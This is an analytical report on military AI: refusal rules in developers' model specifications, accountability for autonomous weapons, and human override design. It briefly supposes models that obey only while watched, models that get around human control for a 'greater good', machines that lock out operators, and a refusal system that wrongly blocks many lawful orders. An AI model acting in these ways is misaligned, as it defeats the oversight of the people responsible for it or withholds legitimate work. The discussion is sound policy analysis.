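Two leading developers have published rules on when their models should refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) borrows the military term "chain of command" and ranks instructions at five levels. At the top are "root" rules, which nobody can override. Below them come OpenAI's system messages, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines that give way to context. Root rules are mostly prohibitions, including bans on breaking the law, directly causing physical harm to people and contributing to catastrophic risks. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. It should generally obey instructions below the root level.

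OpenAI does not want its models to decide for themselves what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one the models should pursue on their own.

Anthropic gives its Claude models more room for moral judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude can act like a "conscientious objector" and decline to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent, even if Anthropic asks. The document compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, singles out that line as part of the constitution's most striking feature. But Claude must not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape control, and it should not resist if someone with the proper authority tells it to stop.

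Askell and colleagues also explain why a model should be slower than a person to act unilaterally. It often lacks context, cannot always check facts or consult a colleague, and may be deceived by someone who wants it to intervene. Its mistakes can also repeat across many conversations. Askell and colleagues therefore prefer that the model raise concerns or decline, ideally before a task begins, just as a surgeon should turn down a doubtful operation rather than stop halfway through.

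It is not clear which approach is safer. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter reported that several people they know prefer models that simply obey, because a model with its own long-term goals may conclude that it has to get around human control for the greater good. But a model that simply obeys will also follow bad orders, which is the henchman problem again.

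Neither set of rules covers weapons in much detail. Anthropic's applies to its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Both companies admit their models do not always behave as the documents intend. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* is more specific about force. OpenAI will not support war crimes or the use of force without appropriate human judgment, but does not require a person to decide on every action. People may instead set the type of target, the area and the duration beforehand. These conditions apply to customers, though OpenAI lists rules for model behaviour among the ways to enforce them.

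### Objections to machines that refuse

Software may judge the law badly. In an early test that O'Keefe and his co-authors cite, GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly 82 percent of the time, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59 percent of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so knowledge of the law is unlikely to remain the main obstacle. Establishing the facts is harder. An order to attack a hospital looks manifestly unlawful, but the commander may know that enemy troops are firing from it and have ignored a warning to stop. A machine with a single video feed cannot tell whether that is true.

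Even a fairly accurate system would be wrong most of the times it refused an order. Suppose one order in 10,000 is manifestly unlawful, and the software refuses 95 percent of those but also 1 percent of the lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful ones and, usually, the single unlawful one. Commanders would soon get used to overruling it. The way to reduce this problem is to limit refusals to extreme cases, as the "manifestly" test does for soldiers, and refer the rest to a person.

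Someone also has to decide whose reading of the law the machine follows. If it relies on its own, it may reach conclusions that no court would accept. If it predicts what a court would decide, it has few rulings to work from, because many questions about military operations never reach a court. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. A machine that accepts them all is a weak check on a president whose lawyers will call anything legal, while one that rejects them puts its own reading above that of elected leaders. If courts control the reading, one judge could change the behaviour of every machine at once. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

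An enemy could exploit the refusals by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks, waving white flags or broadcasting the signal of an airliner. Some of these tricks are already war crimes, and people fall for them too, but soldiers who have lost friends to a false surrender quickly become suspicious. A fleet of drones would keep holding fire until someone updated its software. Meanwhile, it might let a target escape or, if it was defending a city, let a missile through.

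Commanders object that they cannot plan around a weapon that might refuse orders, especially if a company decides the grounds for refusal. During its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon insisted on using the company's model for "all lawful purposes" and said that no company would dictate its operational decisions, Security Management reported. This objection is weaker against AI that follows the law than against AI that follows a company's own ethics. The state already imposes the duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and a machine that refused only those orders would still allow every lawful use the Pentagon asked for. The two sides could still disagree about which orders are manifestly unlawful.

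The refusals also might not last. Hernandez Delgado argues that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting compliance with the law. A model might obey the law while people are testing it and stop when they are not. O'Keefe and his co-authors agree that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably follow any particular set of constraints. For now, refusals are therefore useful as an extra safeguard, but they are not a reason to give a machine more authority.

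### Refusing an order and acting against it

At My Lai, Hugh Thompson refused to take part and threatened to shoot American soldiers, and the army eventually gave him a medal for it. Few people would want a drone to be able to do the same. It might misjudge the situation, an enemy might have faked the evidence, and every copy might reach the same conclusion at once.

Refusing means the machine withholds an action and tells someone. The commander can then send a person, use another weapon or reconsider. Acting against orders means doing something nobody authorised, such as firing at a different target, locking out the operator or carrying on after a command to stop. A wrong refusal can lead to deaths, but people can usually still correct it. An unauthorised attack may be impossible to undo, and a machine that ignores a command to stop prevents people from correcting it.

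Doing nothing can be dangerous, though. If a ship's gun stops firing because two of its rules conflict, the ship may be lost, so OpenAI's default of inaction would suit a chatbot better than a missile defence. A drone that refuses to continue its mission halfway through a flight still has to take its explosives somewhere. Designers have to choose the fallback for each weapon in advance, and the crew has to know what it is.

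Refusals should also be open. Anthropic's rules forbid Claude to do deliberately poor work while implying it is doing its best, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, calls openness about holding back a good rule for people too. In a military system, such openness could save lives. If a reconnaissance program quietly stopped looking for targets in a village, the commander might conclude the village was empty and send troops into it.

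A reasonable rule would let a machine withhold force, ask a question and record its reason, but never use force that nobody authorised or resist a command to stop. The rule would also need to specify who may overrule a refusal. If the officer who gave the order can do so alone, the refusal does little more than delay the order, though the log would record that officer's name. Requiring approval from a second officer or a lawyer from outside the unit would make the refusal a real check, but the delay would be too long for missile defence.

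## Who answers for harm done by an autonomous system?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Its software recognised the surrender but calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a pilot had dropped the bombs, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow considers the people they might charge for the aircraft's attack and concludes that punishing any of them could be unfair.

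Andreas Matthias had already named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), using mostly civilian examples. In one, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, but nobody in the building chose those settings either.

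### The argument for a gap

Together, the two papers make roughly this argument:

1. It is wrong to fight with a type of weapon if there is typically nobody who can fairly answer for the unjust deaths it causes.
2. People can fairly answer for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
3. A sufficiently autonomous weapon will cause unjust deaths that its programmers, makers, operators and commanders could neither predict nor control.
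4. So none of these people can fairly answer for those deaths.
5. The weapon cannot answer for them either, because nobody can punish it.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Matthias supports the premises about control with an everyday rule. We blame a person who burns down a house with a candle, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode. Users learn what to expect from instructions, written or just understood, and so take over control from the maker. But no manual can list what a machine will do if it keeps learning from its surroundings. Such a machine also learns by trial and error, so some of its mistakes are part of how it works rather than defects a better programmer would have removed.

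The moral premise comes from Sparrow, who thinks we owe even our enemies a person who answers for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Matthias reaches a milder conclusion. He does not expect society to give up learning machines, so he wants us to find a legal and moral way to deal with the responsibility gap.

The argument depends heavily on the word "typically". Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. He objects only to weapons for which this is the normal result, so his argument requires most of a weapon's unjust killings to be beyond anyone's control. That condition does not fit weapons in use today well. Sparrow himself compared the autonomous weapons of 2007 to artillery, whose shells sometimes land off target. People chose the gas station that the Russian drone attacked in Zaporizhzhia,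 and the drone's code contained a list of target types.

The premise about control is also too strong. Suppose tests show that a type of drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 200 engagements, and a commander sends 100 of these drones against army trucks on a road that civilians also use. The chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. The commander cannot know which vehicle a drone will wrongly hit, but can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk with other people's lives. People are often held responsible for risks in this way, as a drunk driver is even though he does not know whom he will hit. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee against the next error, but responsibility for taking a risk does not require that guarantee.

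Few people want to hold the machine itself responsible. Sparrow considers docking its wages or destroying it, but argues that this is punishment only if the machine suffers in a way that people would find morally compelling. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be no better than sending a human soldier. The draft text before the UN experts in March 2026 ruled out transferring responsibility to machines, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed.

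In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), the philosopher Michael Robillard objects that Sparrow inconsistently treats the weapon as making decisions but not as responsible for them. Robillard argues that a weapon that really makes decisions is responsible for them, so if it is not responsible, the people behind it made the decisions. Sparrow's best answer is his comparison with child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, yet are too young to be blamed.

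The comparison also weakens his argument, because using children under 15 in combat is a war crime in itself. In 2012 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of that crime, in the court's first conviction, and it did not have to decide who controlled each child. States could similarly make launching certain autonomous weapons a crime in itself.

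### Programmers and manufacturers

A programmer who deliberately makes a drone attack ambulances can be guilty of a war crime, and so can an officer who recklessly sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a city. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) concentrates on the harder case, in which nobody acts intentionally or recklessly and the weapon still does something that looks like a war crime. War crimes generally require a "willful" act, and ordinary carelessness does not count. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) points out that prosecutors may struggle to prove even recklessness if the cause was a misread sensor or something the software had learned. Also, large teams write this software, and often no member understands the whole program.

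A civil claim against the company looks more promising. Rethinking SLIC, a website on liability for international crimes, notes that negligence claims do not require criminal intent. But Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists immunity for military manufacturers as one obstacle to such claims, and that immunity is extensive in the United States.

In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of. The case concerned David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash off Virginia in 1983. His father argued that Boyle could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water.

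Another legal protection comes from the law that lets people sue the US government, which excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis combat system, but a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both in 1992.

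Without these shields, companies would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices, and juries would second-guess military design choices. But the rule from the helicopter case is hard to apply to AI, because the Pentagon can specify which way a hatch opens but not how a neural network will classify every tractor. A company might therefore struggle to show that the government approved the feature that failed. The combat shield doesn't require that proof, so a family whose relative died in an American drone strike would probably still lose.

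### Command responsibility

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's army in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War, when Japanese troops killed tens of thousands of civilians there. American prosecutors charged him with failing to control his troops, not with ordering the killings. A military commission sentenced him to death on December 7, 1945, and he was hanged the following February, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*.

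The US Supreme Court refused to intervene in Yamashita's case. The ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita* quotes the court as saying that he had an "affirmative duty" to take the measures within his power to protect prisoners and civilians. In a dissent reprinted by the Future of Freedom Foundation, Justice Frank Murphy objected that Yamashita was not even charged with knowing of the crimes. The commission that tried him had itself acknowledged that the rapid American advance and poor communications made his troops harder to control.

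Later courts rejected the idea that a commander is guilty whatever he knew. The modern rule is in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the ICC. In the text that Public.Law's *Rome Statute* gives, military commanders are liable for their forces' crimes under these conditions:

- They had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces.
- They knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or were about to.
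- They failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish the crimes.

The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. According to the Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility*, the failure has to be gross. Convictions are hard to win even when the troops are human. The ICC's first conviction under Article 28 came in 2016, against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba for crimes by his militia in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not properly allowed for the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

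A commander answers for a subordinate's crimes, but a drone cannot commit a crime because it has no criminal intent. The commander must also have effective control, which normally includes the power to prevent the act and to punish it. Punishment is useless against a drone, and a commander may be unable to prevent the act if the drone reacts faster than a person can. To establish the commander's knowledge, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information alarming enough to justify an inquiry. Crootof argues that knowing autonomous weapons can be unpredictable would not be enough, just as it is not enough to know, as every commander does, that soldiers sometimes commit crimes.

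Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. It probably should, because robots running the same program share its faults, whereas one soldier's crime is weak evidence about what the next soldier will do. If a drone attacks an ambulance because its software mistakes ambulances for army trucks, a commander who hears about it and keeps launching drones with the same software can hardly claim not to have known about the fault. The accountability gap is therefore largest the first time a new weapon fails in a particular way.

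Some lawyers would adapt command responsibility to machines, so that a commander who had reason to know that a weapon tended to break the law would be liable for failing to prevent the violations. The American military lawyer Geoffrey Corn proposes "procurement responsibility" for the officials who buy the weapon. Crootof replies that these ideas amount to making negligence a war crime. A German court set a precedent in 1921 when it convicted a captain of negligent killing for passing on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. But Crootof thinks punishment makes little sense without moral guilt, and prefers to reserve the term "war crime" for people who are morally guilty.

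A simpler reply is that command responsibility is the wrong doctrine. Marco Sassòli, an international lawyer whom Crootof cites, thinks a commander's responsibility for an autonomous weapon is closer to direct responsibility for their own acts. With an artillery shell, we ask whether the officer should have fired it, not whether the shell committed a crime. This approach works well when the danger was foreseeable, as it was on the road with the trucks. Even there, an ICC prosecutor might fail. The court's statute normally requires that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events, and knowing of a 39 percent chance is probably not enough.

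Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do, even without controlling them. Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to punish officers for things beyond their control is weaker if the officer volunteered. The main benefit might come before any attack, because a general whose own career depended on the weapon would probably demand better tests. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials already put their names to the autonomous weapons they approve, but the directive sets no particular penalty if a weapon goes wrong.

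### What happened after the Kunduz hospital attack

Human control of a weapon does not guarantee that someone will answer for a mistake, so it would be unfair to hold autonomous weapons to that standard. People selected the target, approved the attack and fired the guns when an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on October 3, 2015. The gunship fired for about 30 minutes and killed 42 people: 14 staff members, 24 patients and four caretakers, according to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016).

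The military's investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses. In its summary of their findings, CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the Middle East and Afghanistan, said that the crew had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. It blamed human errors, fatigue, and faulty equipment and procedures. Burns (2016), in *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic*, gives more detail. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew had left at short notice without loading the list. Someone emailed data to the aircraft in flight, but it did not arrive and the sender did not check. The Americans who called in and authorised the attack never saw either building. The ground commander justified the strike as self-defence, but the investigators found no threat.

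Sixteen service members, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary action. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, formal counselling, retraining and, for some aircrew, a review of their flight certification. These measures can end a career, but nobody faced a court-martial. The military paid $6,000 to the family of each person killed and $3,000 to each injured person, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. It also began loading no-strike data into aircraft before take-off and retrained more than 9,000 people.

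General Joseph Votel, who released the report, accepted that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He denied that this was a war crime, saying the term was "typically reserved for intentional acts". Doctors Without Borders disputed that intent was necessary and wanted an independent investigation. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) quoted longstanding American military doctrine that any violation of the law of war is a war crime.

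American military law allows a court-martial for dereliction of duty through simple neglect, even when there was no war crime. Investigators had concluded that the commanders should have known the compound was a hospital. The law therefore allowed a trial, but the generals in charge chose reprimands, a decision that had nothing to do with autonomy.

If an autonomous aircraft had made the same mistake, investigators could still ask who failed to load the no-strike list, who failed to check that the data had arrived and who authorised an attack on a building they couldn't see. There would be no aircrew to blame for misidentifying the hospital, so investigators would look instead at the people who built and tested the recognition software. The more steps an armed force automates, the more the blame would shift to people outside the chain of command, and the contractor shields protect some of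 them.

### Making states pay

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody has identified a guilty individual. Crootof argues that a state that fields an autonomous weapon is responsible for it whether lawyers treat the weapon as a tool or as a soldier, and must make full reparation for serious violations. States also have more money than officers, and they decide which weapons to buy.

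Getting states to pay is difficult. In 1989 Iran took the Flight 655 case to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, then settled in 1996 for $61.8 million without admitting fault. That is more than $200,000 for each person killed, compared with the $6,000 it paid for each death at Kunduz. One likely reason for the difference is that Iran was willing to sue, while the Afghan government was an American ally.

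Most victims have no such option. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. When Crootof wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. In 2012 the court also ruled that states keep their immunity in other countries' courts even for grave crimes their armies commit in wartime. Successful cases can take decades. Congo sued Uganda in 1999 over an invasion, and the court set the compensation at $325 million in 2022.

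Ukraine may become a test of whether victims can be compensated. Since 2024 an international register has recorded claims for damage from Russia's invasion, and in December 2025 more than thirty states signed a convention to set up a commission that will decide them. The families of the three people who died at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia could in principle file claims without proving who or what chose the propane tanks as a target, but Russia has not agreed to pay.

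Crootof wants states to be strictly liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, meaning they would pay even if nobody had been careless. She calls these harms "war torts", after tort law, the domestic law that makes people compensate those they injure. Courts already apply strict liability to dangerous but lawful activities such as blasting with explosives, partly because victims can rarely prove what went wrong. Strict liability would also give states a reason to use the weapons less. If a drone wrongly kills one person in every 1,000 missions, and a state flies 10,000 missions, about ten people are wrongly killed. Under a negligence rule, a state that tested the drone properly owes their families nothing. If it had to pay each family $500,000 regardless, the missions would cost it an extra $5 million, and it might cancel the least useful ones.

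Crootof's original proposal has two weaknesses. First, it covers only violations of the law, and a state could argue that an honest accident was not a violation. Second, it treats machines more harshly than people. If drones made fewer mistakes than pilots, a state might still send pilots to avoid paying, and more civilians would die. A second article, also titled *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. That solves both problems, but states are less likely to agree to it because it would cost them far more.

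States have occasionally compensated victims voluntarily, which gives Crootof some hope. The United States gave about $32 million to civilian victims or their families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. She suspects that governments object more to admitting guilt than to paying. She suggests a special tribunal with independent lawyers who could sue on behalf of victims. But money alone would not satisfy everyone. Zabihullah Neyazi, a nurse who lost an arm and an eye at Kunduz, told reporters that he wanted a trial in Afghanistan, in front of the victims' families.

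### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow worries that nobody can fairly take the blame, but Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that in practice it tends to fall on the person nearest the machine, even if that person barely controlled it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator of an automated system takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

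One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators inferred from other indicators that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored clogged filters for weeks and the control room was badly designed.

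Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control back, and the confused pilots stalled the plane. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially be at fault.

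A weapon with a human supervisor could easily have the same flaw. An armed force might certify a gun as safe because a sailor has three seconds to stop it, then blame the sailor when three seconds are too few. The commander with ninety seconds to approve a target is in a similar position. According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine does not yet say what standard that commander has to meet, so an inquiry would have to invent one afterwards.

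Operators can still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian properly, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. But police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. She deserved some of the blame, but it is harder to explain why only she was charged.

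Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the harm came to light over months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. Military accidents that make headlines within hours are more like the Uber crash. The best protection for operators is to write down before deployment what information, time and power each person will have, and to hold them responsible only for what those allow them to do. Anyone who has the time and grounds to refuse a bad target should still answer for approving it, or operators would have less reason to check.

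### Whom people blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested some of these claims by giving people short stories and asking who is at fault. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) gave Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers to participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. Many were willing to hold the machine morally responsible, though most philosophers think this makes no sense. Participants also blamed the humans less when an autonomous weapon was involved.

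In an earlier, more reassuring survey experiment by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh (2015), participants still held political and military leaders accountable when autonomous weapons caused bad outcomes, and also blamed designers and programmers. In a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019), a human pilot, a drone or an AI system had to decide whether to risk a child's life by striking a terrorist compound. Participants distributed blame differently for people and machines, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that shared the responsibility.

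The clearest support for Elish comes from research on cars. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control. Participants blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. The experiments about weapons do not show such a clear bias against the human operator, perhaps because their scenarios put the machine in charge.

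All these participants reacted to invented cases, and a court that sees the evidence may judge differently. But public opinion affects whether anyone investigates, and people's willingness to blame the machine is convenient for governments. After a strike on a hospital, a defence ministry could announce that it had found a software fault and withdrawn the drones. If the public accepted that as punishment, there would be little pressure to ask who had approved the software or sent the drones to that part of the city.

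## How does a human override work?

An override is any means by which a person can refuse, stop, redirect or recall a machine's action. Some overrides work before a weapon is launched and others while it is on its way to the target. People can also give a weapon instructions before launch, for times when they cannot communicate with it. It is hard to blame an operator for a bad attack if the weapon had no override, or had one that was too slow to use.

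### Six kinds of override

Suppose an army sends a propeller drone to look for mobile missile launchers 300 kilometres inside enemy territory. The drone flies at 180 kilometres an hour and carries fuel for 800 kilometres.

The strictest override requires a person to approve each attack. When the drone finds a possible launcher, it sends a picture to an officer and attacks only if the officer approves. The picture must be clear enough for the officer to judge, since the software may pick out a launcher in an image that looks to a person like a grey smudge. The link must carry the picture out from deep inside enemy territory and the reply back to the drone. An officer with the authority to approve the attack must also be on duty whenever the drone might find something. Filling that post for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each.

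With a veto window, the drone announces that it will attack in, say, 30 seconds, and goes ahead unless someone objects. One person can watch several drones this way, because most announcements need no reply, but that person can never look away for long. The operator needs as good a picture and link as for approval. If the link fails, the drone attacks, whereas a drone that needs approval would hold its fire. Designers can partly fix this by starting the countdown only once the operator's console confirms that it has displayed the warning. Operators also have to know which of the two modes the drone is in. The U.S. Department of Defense requires controls that clearly indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform.

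An in-flight abort stops an attack that has already begun. Crews guiding a missile with a laser can steer it onto empty ground by moving the laser spot. The operator of a Switchblade, a small American attack drone, can call off its final dive and try again. An abort needs a live view of the target, a fast link, an operator who is watching at that moment, and somewhere safe for the weapon to go. Suppose a drone is diving at 50 metres per second when a bus pulls up at the target. The video takes one second to reach the operator, the operator needs five seconds to notice the bus and react, and the command takes another second to reach the drone. The drone covers 350 metres in those seven seconds, so the abort comes too late if the drone was only 300 metres away when the bus pulled up.

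A recall calls off the whole mission, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. It depends little on the drone's sensors, since the reason for it usually comes from elsewhere. A short coded radio message is enough, and it can get through jamming that would ruin a video feed. The army does need a crew to land an armed drone and make its explosives safe. This drone can search for just over an hour after it reaches the area and still get home. After that it can't return, so calling off the mission means crashing the drone somewhere.

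Limits on area and time need no link because people set them before launch. Most of the staff work is in planning, when someone has to study the area, choose the boundaries and decide how long the study will remain valid. The drone needs a reliable clock and has to know where it is, which is difficult when the enemy can jam satellite navigation or broadcast false positions. A drone that relies on a false position may attack a town while its software places it inside the permitted area, so it needs a second way to navigate, such as comparing the ground below with stored images. The December 2025 draft of the UN experts' group, the GGE on LAWS, adds a limit on the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. It also says that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, even by learning during the mission.

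The last kind of override is what the drone does automatically when it loses the link to its controllers. It might carry on, circle and wait, fly home or destroy itself. It usually detects the failure when a regular signal from them stops. If it waits two seconds before responding, any hill that blocks the signal for longer will end the mission, but if it waits ten minutes, it may attack long after its controllers have lost sight of it. The controllers need to know what the drone will do, or they may send their own troops into its path.

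Most real weapons would combine several of these. The UN draft calls for people to be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" for the weapon to be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A drone with no radio could therefore meet that provision with a timer, even though nobody could stop it after launch.

### The time budget

Approval and vetoes are useful only if a person has time to use them. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 15,000 ÷ 300 = 50 seconds. If identifying it takes 20 seconds and firing at it takes 10, one person has 50 − 20 − 10 = 20 seconds to decide, which is enough to look at the screen and perhaps ask a colleague one question.

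Now suppose ten missiles arrive at once. Even if the ship can identify and shoot at all of them in parallel, the same person has 20 ÷ 10 = 2 seconds for each. In general:

time per decision = (distance ÷ speed − identification − firing) ÷ number of missiles

A missile three times as fast would arrive in about 17 seconds, but the ship needs 30 to identify it and fire, even without human review. A helicopter's radar, which can see further over the horizon, might detect the original missiles at 30 kilometres and raise the person's time for each from 2 seconds to 7. Without the helicopter, software that cut identification from 20 seconds to 5 would give the person 3.5 seconds per missile. Automating one step can give people more time for another, as long as the navy does not use the saved seconds to fire sooner.

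Adding people helps less than the formula suggests. Ten operators would have 20 seconds each, but they would have to agree on who handles which missile, and one might stop the gun while another needed it. Nobody can judge ten missiles in two seconds each, so it is probably better to have one officer use the 20 seconds to decide whether the ship is under attack and whether anything friendly is in the air. The gun can then handle the individual missiles.

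When an operator has only two seconds per missile, the system's default affects the outcome more than the operator does. If the gun needs approval for each shot, any missile the operator does not get to may hit the ship. A gun with a veto window will fire at everything the operator does not get to, including a friendly helicopter the software has misidentified. A navy will reasonably choose the veto window for defending against missiles over open water. This also assumes that the operator uses every second well, which people under pressure often do not.

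The same arithmetic applies to software that proposes targets. Five officers who each spend eight hours a day checking proposals have 2,400 minutes between them, which allows four minutes per proposal at 600 proposals a day and 24 seconds at 6,000. No incoming missile limits the time available, so the shortage results from the army's own choices about how many targets to generate and how many people to assign. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

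### When the link fails

Jamming forces a choice between a weapon that nobody can call off and one that anyone with a jammer can stop.

Suppose an army sends 100 drones against targets that operators have picked, and jamming cuts off 60 of them before they strike. In 5 percent of cases, civilians have arrived since the operator last looked. If the 60 drones carry on, they make 57 attacks as planned and three that endanger civilians. If they abort, they endanger nobody, but 57 targets escape. Once jamming reliably turns drones away, the enemy will also notice and have a reason to buy more jammers, and next time all 100 may turn back.

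American policy balances the risk of unintended attacks against the need to complete missions. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive lists jamming, false signals and degraded communications as possible causes of weapon failure, and requires designers to make failures unlikely and limit their consequences. The department says this means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, which the directive does not quantify, while still carrying out the mission. A weapon that never attacked anything would carry the least risk, but the department says that is not its aim.

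A sensible compromise depends on how long ago a person last saw the target. Suppose civilians turn up near a certain kind of target about once an hour, at random. The chance that some have arrived is under 1 percent after 30 seconds without a link, and about 28 percent after 20 minutes. An army could let a drone finish an attack if the link fails in the last half-minute and make it turn away if the link fails earlier. The enemy could still save some targets by jamming from further out, but would need stronger jammers or more of them.

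Both armies in Ukraine also fly small drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. The drone unrolls the cable behind it as it flies, and the pilot gets a clear picture until impact. The cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone to a few tens of kilometres at most, so it cannot be used on a 300-kilometre flight.

Besides jamming a drone's link, an enemy may try to capture the drone. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone that had come down almost intact. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed its link and then fed it false positions, so that it landed in Iran while trying to fly home. American officials blamed a malfunction. If the engineer was right, Iran exploited the drone's automatic response to a lost link.

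An enemy who can forge commands could stop a drone or direct it at a new target. Encryption makes both much harder. The drone should also reject repeated messages, or the enemy could record a real stop command and play it back the next day. Designers can reduce the harm further by building a separate radio channel that can only stop the drone, so that an enemy who took over that channel could not aim the drone at anyone.

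Giving each unit its own stop code is safer than using one code for a whole drone fleet. A single code would be convenient in a crisis, but a spy or dishonest officer could use it to disable every drone. The supplier may also be able to shut down its software, which is why the US government wants to bar suppliers from disabling military systems.

The default should depend on the weapon. A nuclear weapon should stay inert without the right code, as the locks on many of them ensure, because an unauthorised explosion would be far worse than a failed launch. A ship's defensive gun should probably keep firing if the ship loses contact with headquarters, because the sailor at the console can still stop it.

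### Recalling soldiers

Armies can lose contact with human soldiers too. In 1944 the Japanese army sent an intelligence officer, Hiroo Onoda, to the Philippine island of Lubang with orders to fight on and never surrender. He dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as enemy tricks, and came out only in 1974, after his former commander travelled to the island and relieved him in person. Onoda had the same difficulty as a drone that receives an unverified stop command.

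Soldiers can reinterpret their orders when they are out of contact. Suppose a platoon has orders to seize a bridge at dawn so that tanks can cross at noon. Its radio fails, and it finds the bridge full of refugees. The lieutenant knows why she was ordered to seize the bridge, so she can wait two hours, look for another crossing or send someone back for instructions. A drone with orders to attack vehicles on the bridge at dawn has only the options that its designers gave it. If they did not think of refugees, it may attack the vehicles the refugees are driving.

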